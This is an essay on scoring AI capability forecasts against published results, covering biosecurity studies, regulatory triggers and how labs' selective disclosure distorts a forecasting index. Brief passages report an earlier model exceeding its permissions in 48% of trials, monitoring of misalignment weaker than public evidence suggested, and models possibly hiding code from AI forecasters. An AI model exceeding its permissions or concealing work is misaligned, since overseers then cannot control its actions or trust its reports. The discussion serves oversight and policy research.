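A very unlikely result can dominate an averaged index. For example, if a panel gives a model a 1% chance of crossing a threshold and the model crosses it, the standardised surprise is +9.9. It would be better to keep threshold results in a separate index or list them individually.

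A yes-or-no question also doesn't show how far past a threshold a model is, so it helps to ask about several levels at once. Suppose a panel gives Tern, the imaginary model from earlier examples, a 50% chance of reaching at least High and a 10% chance of reaching Critical. If Tern reaches High but not Critical, the two surprises are +0.50 and −0.10.

### A virology test and a laboratory trial

In July 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute published *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, a study of how AI might change the risk of a human-caused epidemic. In the study, 46 experts in biosecurity and biology and 22 superforecasters estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 that would kill more than 100,000 people. They then estimated it again under 13 scenarios in which AI had gained particular capabilities.

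In one scenario, AI matched the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. The median expert thought this would raise the annual risk from 0.3% to 1.5%, and most participants didn't expect it to happen until after 2030. The Institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, found that o3 had already done it by April 2025, so the forecast was more than five years too late.

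Scores on the same test had risen steadily across earlier models. AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* reports that GPT-4o did better than 53% of experts, o1 was in the 89th percentile and o3 was in the 95th. But participants may not have been able to use that trend, because the Institute surveyed them before the o3 result and the test's findings only became public that April. A panel that had seen each earlier model's score would probably have expected models to reach the threshold much sooner.

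Forecasts of a laboratory trial missed in the opposite direction. Active Site, a non-profit that evaluates AI in biology, gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. About half could use the internet, and the rest could also use language models from mid-2025. The main outcome was the share who completed three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless type of virus. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, compare the results with forecasts that 77 people had made beforehand. The last column divides the second figure by the first:

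| | Internet only | Internet and AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median forecast, all 77 | 12% | 27% | 2.3 |
| 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
| 17 virologists | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |

The surprise for the AI group was about −22 percentage points. Superforecasters came closest on both success rates, and virologists were furthest off. But virologists came closest on the ratio between the two rates, which is what matters for uplift. They mostly overestimated how well novices would do in a laboratory, with or without AI.

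Only nine people completed all three tasks, so the ratio is very uncertain. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), which reports the trial, gives a 95% interval of 0.24 to 2.62, which includes all the expected ratios in the table. The AI group's success rate is less uncertain, because four successes among 77 people are compatible with a true rate of roughly 1% to 13%. The median forecast of 27% was therefore too high, but the trial can't rule out that AI doubled novices' chances.

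The direction of the surprise could also depend on which outcome forecasters predicted. Among participants who stayed for the full trial, 80% of those with AI succeeded at growing cells, compared with 63% of those without it. Separately, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that language models could bring people with limited training to expert level or beyond on computer-based tasks. An index should therefore keep knowledge tests, computer-based tasks and laboratory work separate, and use the main outcome that researchers register before each trial.

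### Forecasts that depend on a result

A surprising result matters more if it changes what people expect to happen next. To measure this, organisers can ask for conditional forecasts, such as the chance of an event if a model passes a particular test.

METR and the Forecasting Research Institute tried this in a 2025 pilot with eight AI forecasting experts and ten superforecasters. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* asked for the probability that AI progress would become about three times as fast before 2029. It defined progress as growth in "effective compute", which combines computing power with improvements in algorithms. The threshold was as much growth in two years as in the six years from 2018 to 2024.

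The median expert gave this a 20% chance and the median superforecaster 8%. When asked to assume that AI had outperformed human researchers on month-long, open-ended projects, the groups gave medians of 20.5% and 18%, so that result would resolve most of their disagreement. Beating humans on the day-long tasks in RE-Bench would hardly change either group's forecast, because many participants already expected it by 2027. When choosing tests for an index, it is useful to check how much each result would change forecasts, since one that forecasters already expect will change them little.

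The groups still disagreed about the consequences. For four extreme events, including sudden changes in world energy use and disasters on the scale of COVID-19, the superforecasters' median probabilities were below 0.5% and the experts' were above 18%. The gap remained under the assumption of a threefold acceleration. METR considers all these results only suggestive, because the sample was small and its experts were not representative of the field.

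Conditional forecasts may also be a poor guide to what people will think once the condition is met. Experts in the July 2025 study said the annual risk of an epidemic would be 1.5% if AI matched the top virologists. Parry and colleagues surveyed forecasters after o3's result was public, yet the median estimate was again 0.3%. The two surveys had different participants, some of whom may not have known about the result, so the difference doesn't prove that anyone was inconsistent, but it is a reason not to write a rule that assumes risk has risen fivefold when a model passes the test.

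The laboratory trial had a smaller effect. Of the 65 people who answered a second survey after learning the results, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk, 30 left it unchanged and 9 raised it. Their median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

### What a large surprise could trigger

The easiest response to a surprising result is to test again. If Tern does far better than expected on a biological evaluation, evaluators can rerun it, check for errors and add harder tasks. A result far below the forecast is also worth checking, because the evaluators may not have elicited the model's full ability.

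Human trials are slower and more expensive, so labs can't repeat them for every model. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) proposes training a statistical model on past trials to predict harmful uplift from benchmark scores. Researchers would then run new trials as spot checks, or when the predicted uplift crossed a threshold. Such predictions could be hard to make. In the laboratory trial, mid-2025 models gave novices no clear benefit, although o3 had achieved an excellent virology score only months earlier.

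A large surprise could also lead to outside review. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes a pilot in which METR, Apollo Research and other organisations examine the company's models and safeguards on site. An agreement could give such assessors extra time or access when a dangerous-capability score far exceeds the consensus forecast.

Delay is the most disruptive of these responses, so the rule for triggering it should take false alarms into account. Suppose a standardised surprise above +2 triggers a response. With a well-calibrated panel, about 2.3% of results will exceed that threshold by chance. If each release has ten independent evaluations, about one release in five will have at least one false alarm. That rate might be acceptable if the response is a repeat test, but not if it is a delay of several months.

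In *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts*, the economist Jason Abaluck (2026) proposes a trigger based on forecasts of harm rather than on surprises. A government agency or outside body would build several AI forecasters with read-only access to each lab's code, training runs and research notes. The forecasters would estimate the chance of specific disasters over the next one to twelve months if the lab carried on as planned. If the estimate passed a threshold, the lab would have to pause frontier development while people carried out an audit. It could resume when the forecast risk of doing so had fallen for a fixed period.

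Each forecast would have to be as precise as a contract on a prediction market. One of Abaluck's examples assumes that OpenAI makes a model called GPT-7 generally available before June 2028 without enhanced biosecurity safeguards. The question is whether the model will contribute substantially to an incident that kills at least a million people within the following year or so.

With forecasts, regulators could act before tests show that a model has a dangerous ability. The main difficulty is knowing whether the forecasts are accurate. Disasters of this kind are so rare that nobody can check whether a forecast of a 1% annual risk should have been 0.1%. Abaluck therefore wants to test the AI forecasters on more frequent events, including release dates and the benchmark scores of unreleased models, and to compare them with human forecasters before relying on them. A surprise index would provide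 much of the record needed for that comparison.

Abaluck does not set a threshold. He regards a 10% chance of human extinction within a year as clearly too high, but any lower limit would be controversial. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) cites estimates that differ widely. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the chance of human extinction within the next few decades at 25%, while a panel of experts gives an AI-related catastrophe a 2% chance by 2050. The Institute has launched a public dashboard on which several frontier models forecast such risks. It resembles the one Abaluck proposes, but no regulator is required to act on it.

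Labs would also have a reason to hide information from the AI forecasters. Abaluck suggests audits and heavy penalties for concealment, and accepts that models themselves might hide code. Regulators would learn from the forecasts that some action was needed, but not which action would work.

### Do labs' safety frameworks require forecasts?

Some frameworks require labs to look ahead, but differently from a surprise index. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one under which the lab must judge whether a model is unlikely to reach a danger threshold "absent surprising advances" in techniques for improving it after training. The lab leaves headroom for such improvements but admits that estimating them is very difficult. The forecast is about a model the lab has already tested, and the quoted passage doesn't require a probability or a prediction of the next model's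 scores.

A record of past surprises could help a lab set that headroom. If forecasters usually underestimated six months of improvement by a certain amount, the lab could leave at least that much room below the threshold.

Forecasting was one of the aims of OpenAI's 2023 framework, according to Epoch AI. But the company's public predictions have often been too vague to score. In early 2025 it said it expected its models to cross the High threshold for biological risk "in the near future", but gave no date or probability.

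These rules are also changing. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that OpenAI was rewriting its framework in August 2026. The following month, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that labs should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. A registered forecast of each dangerous-capability result would fit easily into such a document. The lab could keep the forecast confidential until the model's release, and outside assessors could confirm when staff had written it.

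### Objections

Published forecasts could help people who want to cause harm. If experts predict that one model will be unusually good at a particular step in making a weapon, an attacker learns which model to try and what to use it for. The study of computer-based biology tasks acknowledges a similar hazard in its own results, but argues that concealing them would leave governments and biosecurity specialists unprepared. The probability that a model will reach High reveals very little. Written explanations are riskier, so organisers could publish the probability and show the explanations only to vetted reviewers. Abaluck similarly suggests keeping AI forecasters' explanations sealed.

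Another objection is that few people are qualified to make these forecasts. METR's pilot had eight experts, and only 17 virologists forecast the laboratory trial. Specialists may also be unsure of their views. In *Virologist Opinions*, a set of interviews on AI and dangerous biological research, many virologists said they expected to change their minds as they learned more about AI. However, the superforecasters estimated success rates in the laboratory trial more accurately, which suggests that a panel doesn't need to be mostly specialists. A few specialists could explain the test and check the question's wording, while experienced forecasters supplied most of the predictions. Independence may be the harder problem, since the people who know the most about an evaluation often work for the lab or the evaluator and may already have seen the results.

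The most serious objection is that expecting a danger doesn't reduce it. OpenAI had been warning for weeks that Astra might reach the Critical level for cybersecurity. A panel that gave this a 90% chance in late August would have recorded a surprise of only +0.10 when the company confirmed it on 1 September. Yet with the right tools and access, Astra could find new weaknesses in many well-defended systems and work out how to attack them largely on its own. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) explains that the company significantly strengthened its protections for that reason before releasing the model on 3 September. Safeguards have to depend on what a model can do, so a correct forecast can't justify leaving them out, although a surprise can justify adding more.

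## How does selective disclosure by labs distort the surprises?

A surprise index can only use published scores, and labs control much of what gets published. Selective disclosure is a lab's choice of which results to publish, when, and under which test setup. It can move an index up or down even if the models and forecasts don't change.

### One missing score

In the worked example from the 2025 survey, the surprises on four benchmarks averaged +0.27 in log-odds. If one of the four scores had never appeared, the average of the other three would have been quite different:

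| Missing score | Its surprise | Average of the other three |
|---|---|---|
| None | | +0.27 |
| Cybench | +1.03 | +0.02 |
| OSWorld | +0.57 | +0.17 |
| FrontierMath | +0.03 | +0.35 |
| SWE-bench Verified | −0.55 | +0.54 |

Omitting Cybench reduces the average surprise almost to zero, while omitting SWE-bench Verified doubles it. If a lab published only its two most flattering results, the average would be +0.80.

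Routinely omitting weak results does more damage than a single omission because the distortion doesn't average out over time. Suppose a panel is unbiased and its standardised surprises on four tests are independent. The worst of the four will average −1.03, so if a lab always drops it, the other three will average +0.34. If the surprises have a correlation of 0.6, the other three will average +0.22. After enough releases, organisers would conclude that the panel was too cautious, and correcting for this apparent bias would make its forecasts worse.

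### Which scores to publish

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Its announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives scores of 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, 99.9% on the reasoning benchmark ARC-AGI-3 and 100% on ExploitBench. EconoTimes (2026) points out that the announcement gives no score on GDPval, which tests economically valuable tasks from 44 occupations. OpenAI created GDPval and had reported a score for GPT-5.2. The company may have had a good reason to leave it out, such as preferring a newer test, but an index that included GDPval would have had a gap.

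Labs can also add unexpected tests. For the same launch, OpenAI built an evaluation of whether a model exceeds its permissions when facing a difficult or impossible task. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so 48% of the time without production safeguards, and Astra never did. The result may be important, but no panel could have forecast the score on a test it didn't know about. A lab can also stop reporting on a whole subject, as OpenAI did when it removed persuasion from its risk framework.

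### Which test setup

ARC-AGI-3 puts a model into abstract game-like environments without instructions, so it has to work out the rules and the goal for itself. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, tested Astra with two harnesses, meaning the software that connects a model to a test. The standard harness lets a model carry forward notes that it chooses to keep. The "provider adapter" also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compresses long conversations, so the model can reuse earlier work. These are the scores in ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*:

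| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |

With the standard harness, the reasoning setting alone changes the score by 24 points. With the adapter, the scores are 98.6% and 99.9%, a small difference in percentage points but 2.7 in log-odds, more than twice the largest surprise in the 2025 example.

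In November, OpenAI's next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 70.3% with the standard harness and 100% with the adapter. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, stresses that the perfect score required the adapter. If a panel had forecast 75% without specifying a harness, the surprise would have been −4.7 points with the standard harness and +25 with the adapter. The choice also affects how much the new version seems to have improved. It gained 7.6 points over its predecessor with the standard harness but only 0.1 with the adapter, because the predecessor had already scored 99.9% with it.

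Neither score is wrong. The adapter may be closer to what OpenAI's customers get, while the standard harness makes it easier to compare labs. ARC Prize published both, so OpenAI chose only which one to emphasise. A resolution rule that names the harness and the reasoning effort removes most of this problem. The rule should also use the first published figure, because *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) reports that five metrics changed after the launch.

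### Which version of the model

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) analysed two million comparisons from the website Chatbot Arena, covering 243 models from 42 providers. It found that the site had let a few providers test many variants of a model privately and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 private variants in the month before it released Llama 4.

Suppose that all 27 variants are equally good and that luck typically moves each rating up or down by 10 points. The highest of the 27 ratings will be about 20 points above the true level. In a simulation by Singh and colleagues, choosing the best of ten variants raised the expected rating by about 100 points. A model rated 100 points above an equally good opponent would be expected to win 64% of their comparisons, when it would actually win 50%.

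The site's operators objected that variants differ in quality, so the best-rated one may deserve much of its rating. This is a fair point about the simulation, but it doesn't help a forecaster who expected the lab to make only one attempt. Some of the paper's authors work for Cohere, which enters its own models on the leaderboard, as they acknowledge. Their evidence of private testing doesn't depend on the size of the simulated effect.

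Singh and colleagues note that nothing guarantees that the best-rated variant on the leaderboard is the one available to customers. Meta's Llama 4 entry, for example, was an experimental version tuned for conversation. An index should therefore test the model that customers can use on release day.

### When to release, and what stays inside

A lab's best model may exist for months before outsiders can test it. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR had access to internal models' scores on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that adding recent internal models raised the estimated pace of progress from about 1.7 to 1.9 times the earlier rate. He thinks that with public models alone, one could argue that progress had jumped once,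 with no lasting acceleration.

According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the 1.9 estimate has a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8 and falls to 1.4 when every developer's models are included. METR offers two explanations for the lower figure. Earlier scores may have understated the abilities of Anthropic's models, or those models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other labs' models. Understated earlier scores would make recent progress look faster than it was.

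METR's report surprised professional forecasters of AI progress. In August, the most aggressive of the AI Futures Project's model-based forecasts gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by at least 1.7 times in November. Lifland and colleagues calculate that METR's estimates imply a speedup that large. Converting 4% to the standardised scale gives a surprise of more than +1.75. But secrecy can't explain all of the surprise, because Anthropic had already estimated a speedup of at least 1.5 times in a system card published about six weeks before Mowshowitz wrote.

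### Evidence that only some people see

METR published two assessments of Anthropic in the autumn of 2026, and both times METR saw more than the public did. For the October review, METR's staff read the internal version of Anthropic's August risk report, which included examples missing from the public version. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, concluded from these examples that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither. Readers therefore learned that the missing examples indicated weaker monitoring, but not what the examples were.

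In November, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative about the pace of research, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. The company said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. The October evidence was unfavourable to Anthropic's safeguards, and the November evidence concerned how fast its models were improving, so labs may hide more than weak test scores.

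A forecaster with access to the private material would have predicted differently from one without it. An index needs to treat the two as separate groups, or a change in who joins the panel could look like a change in AI progress.

### Forecasting the score and its publication

Epoch AI found that many respondents to the 2025 survey wrongly expected labs to keep high Cybench scores quiet to avoid scrutiny. The guess was plausible, but labs also want to sell to security teams and show that they test for danger. By September 2026, OpenAI was advertising Astra's perfect ExploitBench score in the opening paragraph of its announcement.

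A forecast of a published score combines two beliefs. Suppose a forecaster thinks that Tern, the imaginary model from earlier examples, has a 40% chance of scoring 60% on a hacking test and a 60% chance of scoring 80%. Her expected score is 72%. She also thinks that the lab would certainly publish the lower score but would publish the higher one only a third of the time. The possibilities are then:

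- The lab publishes 60%: 0.4 × 1 = 40%
- The lab publishes 80%: 0.6 × ⅓ = 20%
- The lab publishes nothing: 40%

A published score has a two-thirds chance of being the lower one, so the expected published score is about 67%. If the lab publishes 80%, the surprise is +13 points against this forecast but +8 against the forecaster's 72% forecast of the model's ability. The other five points come from her wrong guess about what the lab would disclose.

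Organisers can separate a lab's decision to publish from its model's performance by asking forecasters two questions. The first is a yes-or-no question about whether the lab will publish a score under the listed setup within 60 days. The second is what score an independent tester would find, which measures the model's performance as long as someone runs the test whether or not the lab publishes anything.

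### What silence reveals

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each showed why a company might disclose even mediocre results. Suppose everyone knows that a lab has tested Tern and that scores of 50%, 60%, 70%, 80% and 90% were equally likely. The lab can't lie, but it can stay silent, and it wants people to think the score is high.

If observers initially assumed that a silent lab had the average score of 70%, a lab with 80% or 90% would publish. Silence would then imply a score of 50%, 60% or 70%, which average 60%, so a lab with 70% would publish too. The remaining scores would average 55%, so a lab with 60% would also publish. Only a lab with 50% would have nothing to gain from publishing, so observers would infer that a silent lab had scored 50%.

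Robert Verrecchia showed in 1983 that this reasoning can stop early if disclosure harms the discloser, for example by helping competitors. Suppose publishing harms Tern's lab as much as losing 12 points of perceived score. A lab with a score of 70% would do better by staying silent, because 70 − 12 = 58, which is less than the 60% that observers would assume if it didn't publish.

Ronald Dye found another limit in 1985. Observers may not know whether the company has any information to disclose. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the lab never ran the test. Silence is then partly innocent, and a lab with a poor score can hide among labs that have no score. With the same five possible scores, the results are:

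| Situation | Scores the lab publishes | Best estimate after silence |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing is free and everyone knows the lab ran the test | 60% to 90% | 50% |
| Publishing costs the equivalent of 12 points | 80% and 90% | 60% |
| There is a 50% chance that the lab didn't run the test | 70% to 90% | about 66% |

AI labs are probably closest to the last two situations. They run many internal tests without listing them all, and a detailed result can reveal something useful to a rival. A missing score is therefore weak evidence of a bad one. Costa likewise argues that missing data on training compute can't be treated as missing at random, because it depends on labs' disclosure practices.

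Selective disclosure is harder to interpret for dangerous-capability evaluations because a high score can be bad news. If a lab withholds a biological result, observers may not know whether it wanted to hide a dangerous ability, hide a disappointing one, or keep details from an attacker. They then can't tell whether the result was above or below the forecast, so organisers shouldn't fill the gap with a low score.

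### Lessons from company earnings

In a typical quarter, roughly three-quarters of S&P 500 companies report earnings above analysts' consensus. An unbiased consensus would not be too low so often. This happens partly because companies influence the forecasts. *The Walk-Down to Beatable Analyst Forecasts* (Richardson, Teoh and Wysocki, 2004) found that analysts tend to start too high and then lower their forecasts until companies can beat them. The pattern was strongest when the company or its managers sold shares after the earnings announcement.

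A lab could do the same to a panel. Suppose the consensus for Tern is 72% and the lab's staff start describing the model as a modest update. The panel lowers its forecast to 69%, and Tern scores 74%, so the surprise is +5 points instead of +2. Weekly copies of the forecast would show the decline, and organisers could calculate a second surprise from the forecast made before the hints. If this happened often, positive surprises would tend to follow cuts in the forecast, and organisers could detect that pattern with the regression for slow updating.

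There seems to be no documented case of a lab deliberately lowering forecasts to beat them. Labs also have reasons to raise expectations, since they need investors and customers. The closest example concerns the pace of Anthropic's research rather than a test score. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in August the company publicly put the speedup from AI at less than twofold. A confidential version of its risk report gave a central estimate just under two, but called a higher overall figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one leading indicator and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The public statement wasn't false, since it matched Anthropic's central estimate, but it suggested a smaller speedup than the full report would have. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026)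 that catastrophic risk was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

Since 2000, the US rule Regulation Fair Disclosure has required a listed company that gives important unpublished information to analysts or certain investors to give it to the public too, at the same time if the disclosure is intentional and promptly if it is accidental. The rule still lets companies withhold information from everyone, and most of the distortion in an AI index would come from labs choosing which results to report. Organisers could still borrow the idea by requiring panel members to share with the whole panel anything a lab tells them about an unreleased model.

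People inside a lab can also bet on what they know. *Wired* reported in February 2026 that OpenAI had dismissed an employee for using confidential company information on prediction markets such as Polymarket. The company didn't identify the trades, so the case doesn't show that anyone has traded on an unpublished benchmark score.

Insider trading would shrink surprises. If an insider who knows that Tern scored 78% pushes a market's forecast from 72% to 77%, the surprise falls from +6 to +1 points. The forecast is more accurate, but it no longer shows what outsiders expected. An index with cash prizes would give insiders the same incentive to use what they know, so organisers should exclude lab and evaluator staff from the prizes and the consensus.

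### Why labs withhold results

Labs sometimes have good reasons to withhold results. Details of a biological evaluation can help an attacker, and research metrics can help a competitor with worse safeguards. Publishing a score could also mislead people more than leaving it out if the benchmark contains faulty problems or the model saw the answers in training.

Tests can also be expensive. ARC Prize spent about $26,000 on Astra's best run with the standard harness and $48,000 on its medium-effort run, where the model needed more actions to finish. Running every model under every setup would be hard to justify, especially for a small lab.

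Competition makes voluntary openness harder. In the RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) warn that a lab may not want to be alone in developing or sharing measures of how far AI has automated AI research, because it could lose ground to rivals or attract regulators' attention. They suggest common standards, set through industry commitments or agreements that governments help to arrange. The same argument applies to benchmark scores, since a lab that publishes all of its scores looks worse than an equally capable lab that withholds the unflattering ones.

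### A fixed list and outside testing

The easiest remedy is for organisers to publish a list of tests, setups and deadlines before they know which models are coming. The list can't make a lab report anything, but it shows which results are missing and keeps favourable new tests out of the average. Organisers have to follow the list too, because dropping a test after seeing that a lab performed badly would introduce the same bias.

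Outside testing is stronger because once a model is on sale, an evaluator can usually test it and publish the results without the lab's permission. Sarma and colleagues recommend keeping test questions private and basing evaluators outside the labs. For Chatbot Arena, Singh and colleagues propose permanently publishing every submitted variant's score and limiting the number of private variants, perhaps to three at a time. They also found that 205 of the 243 public models had stopped appearing in comparisons without notice, although the site listed only 47 as retired. People who maintain an index therefore have to track what evaluators omit as well as what labs omit.

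Testing before release or inside a lab still depends on the lab's cooperation. METR took no payment for its November assessment, but Anthropic supplied free tokens and could redact non-public information. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided computing power between capabilities and safety. One member of METR's team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. METR acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access.

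Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is too small and too close to Anthropic's staff, and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. These are serious objections to relying on METR as a regulator, but they matter less for a benchmark score that other evaluators can reproduce.

### Sealed results and missing scores

A lab that can't publish a result yet could give the score and test setup to an outside assessor as soon as the test ended, and the assessor would make them public on a fixed date. The lab could then no longer wait to see the consensus before deciding whether to publish. For sensitive tests, the assessor might release only the result's percentile in the panel's forecast. A lab could still run a test several times and submit only the result it likes, so the assessor would need to see the log of all runs.

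When a score never appears, organisers can show how much it might have mattered. Suppose SWE-bench Verified is missing from the 2025 example and they assume that its surprise was somewhere between −1.5 and +1.5 in log-odds. The other three surprises add up to +1.63, so the full average must lie between:

(1.63 − 1.5) ÷ 4 = +0.03

(1.63 + 1.5) ÷ 4 = +0.78

If Cybench is missing instead, the range runs from −0.36 to +0.39. Both ranges include the true average of +0.27, whereas the simple averages of the remaining scores were +0.54 and +0.02. Each missing score widens the range by 0.75, so with two of the four scores missing it would be too wide to be very informative. It would still show readers that the set was incomplete.

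Organisers could instead assign a poor result to every missing score, such as the panel's 10th percentile. Labs would then have a reason to publish any better score, much as in Grossman and Milgrom's argument. But this rule would penalise labs that withhold results for security reasons, and it makes little sense where a low score is reassuring. It would suit ordinary benchmarks that any lab can run, while ranges are safer for dangerous-capability evaluations.

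Each reading should also come with a non-reporting rate, the share of listed results that never appeared. If a lab reports 15 of 20, its rate is 25%. You can't tell from the rate why scores are missing, so organisers should ask the lab to mark each missing result as "not tested" or "tested but withheld". These labels remove the uncertainty in Dye's argument without revealing the scores.

METR already does something similar for redactions. Its agreement with Anthropic let it disclose whether the company had removed anything and whether METR's findings depended on the removed material. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that, except where noted, no redacted information was important to its conclusions. In an earlier review of Anthropic's report on sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) listed the public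 and non-public evidence separately.

### What the law requires

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a report when they release a new or substantially modified frontier model. The report must summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. Developers may redact information to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe the kind of information removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation.

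The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. They must also keep technical documentation that includes evaluation results and the computing power used in training. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties, test models itself and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The documentation goes to regulators on request, but the public may never see it.

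Neither law requires a lab to publish its score on a particular benchmark or to use a standard test setup. California's rule on redactions is more useful for an index because a lab has to acknowledge some of the gaps in its disclosures. European regulators may eventually hold more complete results than any public panel, but forecasters can't be scored against results that stay confidential.
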